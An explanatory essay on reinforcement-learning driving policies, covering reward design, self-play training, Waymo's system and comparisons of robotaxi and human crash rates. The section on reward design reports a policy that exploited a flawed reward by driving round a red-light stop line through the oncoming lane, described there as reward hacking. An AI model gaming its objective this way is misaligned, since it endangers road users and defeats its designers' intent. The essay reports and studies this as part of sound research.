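# Whether reinforcement-learning agents should make split-second decisions in road traffic and other dangerous settings

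## How a learned driving policy works and what it decides in a fraction of a second

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving vehicle's software that turns sensor data into the vehicle's next movement, such as steering slightly left, holding its speed or braking. Engineers used to write this software by hand as rules. In many current vehicles, a neural network handles much of this task. The network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers have been tuned by a training procedure on recorded or simulated driving. Reinforcement learning is one such procedure, and it works by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and is adjusted to earn more reward next time. The finished policy chooses a new action many times a second, too fast for a person to review each one, and a bad action in traffic can kill someone.

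Whether to allow this is a question for regulators as much as for engineers, and existing law fits it badly. States have one body of rules for human drivers and another for the vehicles they drive. In the view of the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the work of an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, neither suits a vehicle that does its own driving. The question also covers four different permissions, and an argument against one of them may not touch the others:

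- A policy that keeps learning on the road. Its behaviour changes while passengers are using it.
- A frozen policy acting alone. Training ended before release, and the network's output goes straight to the steering and brakes.
- A frozen policy behind a runtime check, a separate component that can block or replace the policy's action.
- A frozen policy under a human supervisor, who watches the road, can take over, and remains responsible.

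In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) expected most important applications to need some learning after release, because a policy that no longer learns works only in strictly regulated, static surroundings. City streets are not static, but driverless taxis have mostly used a different approach. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, said that it retrains its software away from the road, tests it in simulation and releases the new version only after a safety review. This implies that the policy does not change between releases.

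Vehicle regulators also lean against policies that keep learning on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a session of the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. The carmakers' representative there supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software needs its own approval if it affects the vehicle's approval. Draft UN guidance from 2023, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would bar updates from significantly changing certified functions without renewed certification. A policy that changed itself on every trip would keep becoming a new, unapproved version. The current dispute is therefore about frozen policies, which stop learning before they are deployed, and about what safeguards should apply before their decisions reach the brakes.

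### State, action, reward, return

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next: where each car and person is, how fast they are moving, how wet the road is, whether a cyclist means to turn. A vehicle gets only an observation, which is a partial and noisy reading of the state. An action is anything the vehicle can do at one step, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action based on an observation. After each step in training, the program receives a reward, a number calculated by a formula called the reward function. Whittlestone and colleagues explain that the reward measures how well the program did but does not necessarily specify what it should have done.

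For example, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, trained a policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, and then let it drive a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. The observation consists of an overhead map of the van's surroundings, the van's speed and its route. The map has 192 by 192 cells and 14 layers for categories such as road surface, vehicles and pedestrians. The action is two numbers that set how sharply to turn and how fast to go. The reward combines conventional driving terms, such as a penalty for collisions, with a score from a model that compares the scene with verbal descriptions of good and bad driving.

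Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Because both traffic and the policy can behave differently from one drive to the next, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return over many drives. Textbooks write this average as J(π) = E[G], where π is the policy.

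An engineer sets the discount factor γ before training starts, and it determines how much a future crash counts in the policy's current decision. Suppose that a collision subtracts 100 points, that the policy acts 20 times a second, and that its present course leads to a crash in four seconds, or 80 steps. With γ = 0.99, the crash lowers the current return by 100 × 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 points. With γ = 0.9, it lowers the return by only about 0.02 points, so a tiny gain in speed would outweigh it.

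After training, Huang and colleagues discard the whole reward computation before the van drives, keeping only a small network that converts observations into actions. When a child runs into the road, the network evaluates a fixed function rather than adding up harms, and any trade-off in that function was set during training. Some learned planners do compare options while driving. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system from the company Hello Robotaxi and two Chinese universities that can draft several candidate paths and use a learned scorer to pick one. The comparison nearly doubles the decision time, from 102 to 198 milliseconds.

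### Written rules, imitation, trial and error

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, a car that follows written rules responds as an engineer specified: if an object of the class "pedestrian" is closer than the stopping distance plus a margin, brake fully. Anyone can read such a rule and argue about the margin. The difficulty lies in the system around the rule, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving, describes as traditionally a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Each module has a clear task, and failures are fairly easy to locate, but the connections between modules are fragile. A prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use, and each handover can lose information that the sensors captured.

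Imitation learning adjusts a network until its output resembles what human drivers did in recordings, so nobody writes a rule for braking. Researchers steered vehicles this way long before the present boom, with a system called ALVINN that mapped road images to steering commands. The method's weakness is that good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. A small error takes the car slightly off the human's path, into a situation with fewer examples, where the next error is likely to be larger. Guan and colleagues describe how these errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

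Reinforcement learning lets the policy learn from its own mistakes. In a simulator, the policy can encounter the pedestrian thousands of times, brake too late, receive a penalty and adjust. This gives it practice in the situations that its own errors create. Guan and colleagues nevertheless find that reinforcement learning has played a smaller part in this field than imitation learning. They judge it most useful as a complement, for handling traffic that reacts to the car and for recovering from the policy's own errors.

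Reinforcement learning takes a huge number of attempts, so training happens in simulation. The policy in *MILER* (2026), trained for rough terrain, needed a billion simulated samples from more than two million practice runs, which took about 68 hours on a single graphics processor. It then drove two real vehicles around a three-kilometre test track, three laps each, with no human intervention. One vehicle stopped on its last lap because the software reacted too cautiously to a supposed obstacle. Huang and colleagues' van followed a car, avoided obstacles and stopped at a stop sign without any training on real roads. These are small demonstrations under chosen conditions, but they are useful here because the role of reinforcement learning in them is public, unlike in commercial fleets.

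### From sensor to brake in a Waymo car

Waymo has published enough to outline how its car would process the same pedestrian. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect the pedestrian's movement. A network that Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder combines their data over time. It produces a list of objects with their attributes, and embeddings, which are long rows of numbers that carry information for which nobody has defined a category.

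A second network, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images more slowly. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the model can prompt the car to turn round or choose another route even if the lane beside it is clear. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control, so this one presumably contributes little to the first moment of braking.

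Both networks feed a "world decoder", which predicts what the pedestrian and the nearby traffic will do and generates a trajectory, the car's planned path. A separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and serves as a backstop if the plan risks a collision. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based and says it uses techniques from reinforcement learning, so the check is not wholly hand-written. Waymo's design thus belongs with the frozen policies behind a runtime check. The company rejects a pure "end-to-end" network, which would go straight from camera pixels to steering, because its failures would be hard to understand.

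Waymo does not describe the last step, turning a trajectory into brake pressure. Huang and colleagues' van uses ordinary control engineering for this step. The policy outputs a path curvature κ, which a written formula converts into a front-wheel angle, δ = arctan(Lκ), where L is the distance between the axles. A standard controller then works the accelerator and brake until the van reaches the desired speed. So a vehicle may rely on some hand-written code even when its policy was learned entirely by trial and error.

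Waymo trains its driving software, the Driver, using a Simulator, which generates traffic that reacts to the Driver, and a Critic, which grades the driving. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and learns by reinforcement from rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, the Critic searches records of real trips for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives as training material, and the revised Driver goes back through simulation and the safety review. The simulated world can include events the fleet has hardly ever met. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) gives the example of snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

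Waymo's largest models are too big to run in the car in real time, so the company uses them as teachers for smaller student models, which learn to reproduce what the teachers do. This process, called distillation, is a form of imitation, so the network on board may have copied behaviour that reinforcement learning shaped in a larger one. Waymo does not specify at which of these stages the trial and error takes place.

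Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the reward function, the size of the onboard models, the time from sensor reading to braking, or how often the validation layer steps in. Waymo also does not disclose how much of the Driver's training is reinforcement learning and how much is imitation. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides by the company's head of machine-learning infrastructure, describes the training only as "multi-stage training". Any evidence from Waymo's roads reflects the combined effect of sensors, maps, several networks, the validation layer and the company's release procedure, so it cannot show how much of the result, good or bad, reinforcement learning produced.

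### What a second is worth

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. Suppose it can brake at 7 m/s², a firm stop on dry road, and a pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead. The braking distance is v²/2a, or 13.8 metres, whether a person or a learned policy is driving. The only difference is how far the car travels before the brakes take effect.

| | Reaction in 1.5 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
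| Distance before braking | 20.8 m | 4.2 m |
| Braking distance | 13.8 m | 13.8 m |
| Total | about 35 m | about 18 m |
| Pedestrian at 25 m | hit at about 42 km/h | car stops 7 m short |

The slower driver has only 4.2 metres left to brake and loses little speed before the impact. A driver who reacts in less than about 0.8 seconds stops in time. If a human had to approve the machine's decision to brake, they would first have to perceive the scene, which would use up the machine's whole advantage in reaction time.

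Waymo publishes no reaction time, so the 0.3 seconds is an assumption, though a plausible one. The control loop in Huang and colleagues' van runs 20 times a second and needs about 27 milliseconds of computing per cycle, of which the policy takes two. Wang and colleagues report about 110 milliseconds for a much larger system driving a simulated car, slightly more than the 100 milliseconds between its decisions.

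According to Wang and colleagues, the stronger driving models of the same type as theirs take 340 to 790 milliseconds per decision, in which a car at 50 km/h travels between 5 and 11 metres. Their solution, which resembles Waymo's, is to run a large, slow model in the background while a small, fast one acts. In an emergency, the large model may respond too late, even though it is better at interpreting unusual situations.

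A quick reaction also doesn't help if the machine detects the pedestrian late or mistakes her for something else. The map that Huang and colleagues' policy receives extends only about ten metres ahead of the centre of the van it drives. At 50 km/h, that van could not stop within the mapped area even if the policy computed instantly. The speed before the pedestrian appears often matters more than the reaction time afterwards. A human who passes the parked van at 30 km/h and still takes 1.5 seconds to react stops in about 17.5 metres, slightly less than the machine needs from 50 km/h. A driving policy also chooses its speed past the parked van, and does so many times before there is any emergency.

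### Where such systems drive today

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Earlier in 2026, it reported giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to TechCrunch, cited in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The fleet has roughly 4,000 cars. Waymo plans to expand it to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

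Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities in China and abroad by October 2026 and had driven more than 390 million automated kilometres, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, a report on the company's third-quarter results. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes miles under human supervision. Supervised driving, in which a person must watch and remains responsible, tests a policy far less severely than driverless operation. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving.

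Every driverless service also has an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive. That domain can shrink quickly. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА. Waymo continued its city rides and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

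## Why train by trial and error, and what the reward leaves out

An engineer can write rules only for situations that someone has thought of, and others keep arising in traffic, such as a police officer waving cars past a collision or a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway at once. Recordings of human drivers cover more of these cases than any rulebook, but Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, called it impossible to obtain expert examples for every situation a car may meet. Besides the drift into unfamiliar situations, imitation has the weakness that nothing in the recordings marks a collision as bad. A network that copies a human's path almost perfectly therefore counts as a good imitator even if it clips a parked car on the way.

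In reinforcement learning, a reward scores the agent's actions, and a simulator lets the agent crash without hurting anyone. Waymo (2026) published a simulation of its car evading a vehicle going the wrong way, which starts from a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar images. Nobody could stage that encounter thousands of times on a public road. Waymo points out that replaying the original recording would not be enough either, because recorded traffic carries on regardless of what the car does. A policy can learn the effects of its own swerve only if the other vehicles react to it.

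*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by researchers at Waymo and Google, measured how much trial and error adds to imitation. The researchers cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second clips and ranked the clips by how likely they were to end in a collision or near miss. The reward was a deliberately simple penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge, so everything else about good driving had to come from imitation. The table gives the share of clips in which each policy hit something or left the road, after training on the most difficult tenth of the clips.

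| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of clips | Failures, all clips | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest clips, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitators. That advantage disappeared in the full mix of traffic, where reinforcement learning alone did worst, swerving and accelerating abruptly in ways no human driver had demonstrated. The test was somewhat unfair to any policy that left the human's path, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of the combined policy's failures and found that in 15 of them a replayed vehicle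 drove into the car. The study supports adding trial and error to imitation for rare and dangerous moments, but gives little reason to rely on trial and error alone.

### Practice against copies of itself

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, nevertheless trained their policy without any human recordings. They used self-play, a method known from chess and Go programs, in which copies of the policy also control all the other road users, so the traffic improves as the policy does. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each.

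Identical drivers would make poor practice, so the simulator gave each road user its own reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers were also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The policy could not identify which kind of driver it was facing.

Training covered 1.6 billion km, several times what Waymo's fleet has driven without a human at the wheel. It took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers put the computing cost at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. The system has only six million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Half belong to the policy and half to a second network that estimates future reward during training.

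Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. One was Waymax, a simulator that starts from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, where the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenarios. The researchers, who were assessing their own policy, reviewed all the collisions. They attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by cars the simulator controlled and 41.7% to scenarios that began with a collision already under way, and judged the other five avoidable. Even by their count, that is about one avoidable crash per 20 hours of driving, although such clips contain more awkward moments than an ordinary trip.

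The study also reports an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, but this figure comes from a different test. Every other road user ran the same policy, with settings that put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances. The figure therefore shows how rarely identical, careful drivers have incidents with one another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare it with human averages of 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco, which people achieve on real roads among strangers. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which appeared in the same month, still placed the best reinforcement-learning drivers far below the human standard.

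### From the simulator to the street

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that their work supports no claims about the physical world until someone transfers a policy trained in their simulator to it. The simulator simplifies the physics and gives the policy the positions and speeds of nearby road users, which a real car must work out from its sensors.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report meeting the second problem when they tried the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to drive a real car. Their early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds until they added a limit on tyre grip. When they moved policies into another simulator, CARLA, the cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. They fixed this by randomly varying the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10% during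 training. Since a policy can fail when moved from one simulator to another, success in either simulator is weak evidence that it will work on a real street.

Sisask and colleagues' finished policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for the 2025 policy. This is more a weak replication than a refutation, because their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on far less simulated driving. Still, they judge that their policies collide and leave the road too often for real use.

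Human behaviour is harder to simulate than tyre grip. Policies trained only with copies of themselves can settle on habits that work among the copies but confuse people. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies at intervals during 100 billion steps of self-play and found that more training did not close the performance gap between familiar traffic and traffic that followed a different model. The paper credits the varied rewards of the 2025 study with helping with this problem. *SHRED* (2026) goes further and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving, rewards and goals. In the 2025 simulator, even pedestrians moved according to the equations for a vehicle.

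A small amount of human driving also helps. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a simple imitator on 30 minutes of recordings. They then ran self-play with a bare reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a penalty whenever the policy's choices strayed from the imitator's:

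total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × (difference from the imitator)

Training lowers this total, and λ sets how strongly the human example influences the policy. In replayed human traffic, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenarios, compared with 2.1% for pure self-play and 1.6% for an imitator trained on 52 days of recordings. With three hours of recordings, the crashes were also milder. The share in which speed changed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

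With the human example, the policy left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios compared with 0.6% under pure self-play. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the rate of at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The "humans" in these tests were recordings that could not react. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to real roads.

Researchers have begun to work on the sensor problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving policies trained on simulated camera images transfer to real-world images after a light adjustment of the perception part. The van in Madison and the off-road vehicles described earlier show that policies can transfer to real machines under chosen conditions.

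For city traffic, it is still unclear how to tell whether a simulator is realistic enough. Waabi, a developer of self-driving vehicles, compares its system's driving in matched real and simulated situations and reports a realism score of 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, wants developers to prove such realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. A high average could still hide errors in emergencies, for which there are few real events to compare.

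### What the reward asks for

Even in a perfect simulator, an agent would learn to drive badly if the reward were wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight checks for flawed rewards and applied them to 19 published studies. One check tests whether the reward ranks two trips as any sensible person would. The researchers compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine studies gave enough detail to calculate both scores, and in seven of them the crash scored higher.

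Another check is to calculate how often a car can crash before driving scores no better than staying parked. If the reward is +1 per kilometre, −100 per crash and 0 for staying parked, the break-even point is one crash every 100 km. A car that crashes every 101 km earns 101 − 100 = 1 point between one crash and the next, which is more than 0, so the agent chooses to drive.

The penalty would have to be 829,000 points to match the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which road standards do not apply.

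The break-even point matters because caution can reduce the distance a car covers in a given time. Otherwise, a car that never crashes would score highest, and training would favor it. Suppose that a careful policy drives 829,000 km with one crash and earns 829,000 − 100 = 828,900 points. A hastier policy that covers 1% more distance in the same time and crashes ten times earns 837,290 − 1,000 = 836,290 points, so training would select the hastier policy.

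Simply raising the penalty can keep the policy from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 829,000 points, almost any attempt to drive scores far below zero. Staying parked scores 0, and training can get stuck doing that. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that is already competent, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress got their car moving with little loss of safety, but a large one made it more dangerous.

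Training optimises the policy only for what the reward formula includes. Sisask and colleagues' formula had general penalties but no specific term for how the car should treat pedestrians. Their policy stopped in 39% of tests with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, and drove through in front of the pedestrian in 15% of tests where they were already crossing. The formula did penalise crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove round it in the oncoming lane. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term Knox and colleagues dislike because it implies the program is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

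Adding reward terms to encourage good habits can also backfire. At least 13 of the 19 studies added such terms, for instance a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Discounting also has side effects. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less, because after a longer wait the gain from reaching the destination sooner could outweigh the penalty for running the light.

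Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by hand until the car drove acceptably. Commercial fleets' rewards may be much better, but outsiders cannot check because the companies do not publish them. A regulator could ask a company for its break-even distance per crash without asking for the whole formula. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least make the trade-offs visible, including the ethically disputed price of a life.

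### Learning on real roads

Letting the car learn on the road would avoid the simulator's errors. Kendall and colleagues did this in 2018 at Wayve, a British self-driving company, with a small electric car, one camera and a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was the distance travelled before the safety driver took over. Starting with random parameters, the car's model learned to keep it in its lane within a handful of attempts.

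During training, the software added random noise to the steering and speed the policy chose. This is called exploration. A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. More noise gave more varied experience but made the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate. A year later, Wayve used imitation learning to move on to complex city streets, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023).

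Letting a policy explore on a public road needs a stronger justification than driving there with a frozen policy. A frozen policy takes the actions its training favoured, and its test results apply to the software on the road. An exploring policy sometimes deliberately departs from its best-known action, and each update makes the earlier tests less informative. People nearby bear the extra risk, while later passengers and the company benefit.

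Such a risk could be defensible only if the lesson were valuable and the company had no safer way to learn it. Usually there is a safer way. Waymo says there is no substitute for real driverless miles, but a fleet can gather those miles with frozen software. It can also observe how people respond to its cars' normal driving without making deliberate mistakes.

The strongest argument for exploration is that it can reveal reactions that neither simulators nor records capture, such as how cyclists respond to a new way of overtaking. A company could test some of these on a closed track, or vary only choices that stay well within safe limits. It can't rely on crashes themselves for training, because at the average American rate a fleet would have to drive more than 8 million km to have ten police-reported crashes, and it could learn faster only by crashing more often.

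## The argument from fewer deaths and injuries

The main argument for letting automated systems drive starts from how badly people do it. Crashes killed 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, about 100 a day, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, from the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA gives the rate as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the second lowest since its records began in 1975. The argument runs as follows:

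1. Human driving kills and injures a great many people.
2. The automated system causes less of this harm than human drivers do in the same conditions.
3. A state should permit whatever causes less harm, unless it involves some other wrong that outweighs the gain.

If no such wrong exists, the state should therefore permit the system in those conditions. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second depends on measurement, and the measurements are much better for injuries than for deaths. The third is open to objections that crash statistics cannot resolve, such as an unfair division of the risk between road users.

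### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. That means about three serious or fatal crashes, compared with an expected 58. Both percentages include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

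Waymo also breaks the injury crashes down by type. The table shows the largest groups.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
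| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's advantage is largest in crashes that a driver can usually prevent, such as hitting a post or turning across someone's path. It is smaller in rear-end collisions, which make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Waymo had nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

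The expected numbers come from a human benchmark, so the percentages are only as accurate as that benchmark. Waymo builds it from police crash records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where it drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. The benchmark for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 0.67.

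NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. If the true number of crashes is 1.47 times the reported number (1/0.68), removing this adjustment would lower the human benchmark to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, because companies must report injury crashes that a private driver might conceal, but it applies a national estimate to five cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

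The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars count toward the human total, but when a human driver hits a Waymo, only one vehicle counts toward Waymo's total. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark should be higher for a taxi fleet that is busy then. The benchmark accounts for weather only through the choice of counties, none of which gets much snow.

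Waymo's researchers have put the method through peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo now updates the results as its cars drive more miles, and it publishes its mileage and the identifiers of the crashes it counted so that others can repeat the calculation.

### What outsiders found

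Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that this was necessary because, until 2025, a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. Only 22% of the 736 crashes were judged serious enough to report to the police.

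Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, Smart Cities Dive reports. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, which eases the concern that a car might avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that they run into it.

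The results by city are less uniform. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting by district probably widens the gap further. A third analysis would be most useful for San Francisco.

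Both the IIHS judgements and the federal records depend on the companies' own descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same kind of reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the operator's wording. Human readers may be less influenced by this wording, but they rely on the same kind of description.

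Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects the main criticisms from independent researchers. One is that a crash can't injure passengers if the car has none. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without passengers.

Jang measured how much empty cars make driverless crashes appear less severe. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes examined, in 44% of those with a passenger aboard, and in 66% of human crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, which is separate from how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes also fell by 82%. This makes empty seats an unlikely explanation for most of Waymo's record.

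In Zipper's essay, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan also objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways too, so the comparison for city streets is still fair in this respect. The comparison provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison.

### Tesla's comparison

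Tesla's figures are for a system that a human driver must supervise. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, compares Teslas using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with manually driven Teslas that had the usual active safety features. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with the system on, depending on the class of road. Drivers covered nearly two billion miles with it in 2025.

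The difficulty is that drivers choose when to switch it on. Tesla acknowledges that the fleet comparison does not control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. Suppose that a car has one crash per million miles in dry weather and three in rain, whoever is driving. If owners use the system in dry weather for 95% of its miles, and 70% of manual miles are dry, the results are:

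system on: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10

driving by hand: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 3 = 1.60

The system appears to prevent 31% of crashes although it prevents none. Collecting data over more miles would only measure the same misleading difference more precisely. Tesla sorts its data by road class, which removes some of this bias, and says that the results are associations, not estimates of cause and effect.

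In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's public safety claims. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, the senators objected that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes milder crashes. It had also compared its fairly new cars with the whole, much older American fleet. The comparison for European regulators avoids the second mistake because it compares Teslas with other Teslas.

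The senators also criticised Tesla for attributing a crash to the system only if the system was active within the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the car steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel six seconds before impact, Tesla attributes the crash to the driver. They also wrote that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data.

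Tesla's driverless taxis have a much shorter record than Waymo's. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in Austin in roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January. That is about one every 57,000 miles, which Fortune reported as four times worse than human drivers by Tesla's own measure. This ratio probably overstates the difference, because companies report minor contacts that human drivers ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Still, Tesla's record gives no reason to assume that its taxis are as safe as Waymo's.

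### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet's total depends heavily on luck. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet with no deaths is safer than human drivers, its mileage must be so long that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of the same result:

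e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ

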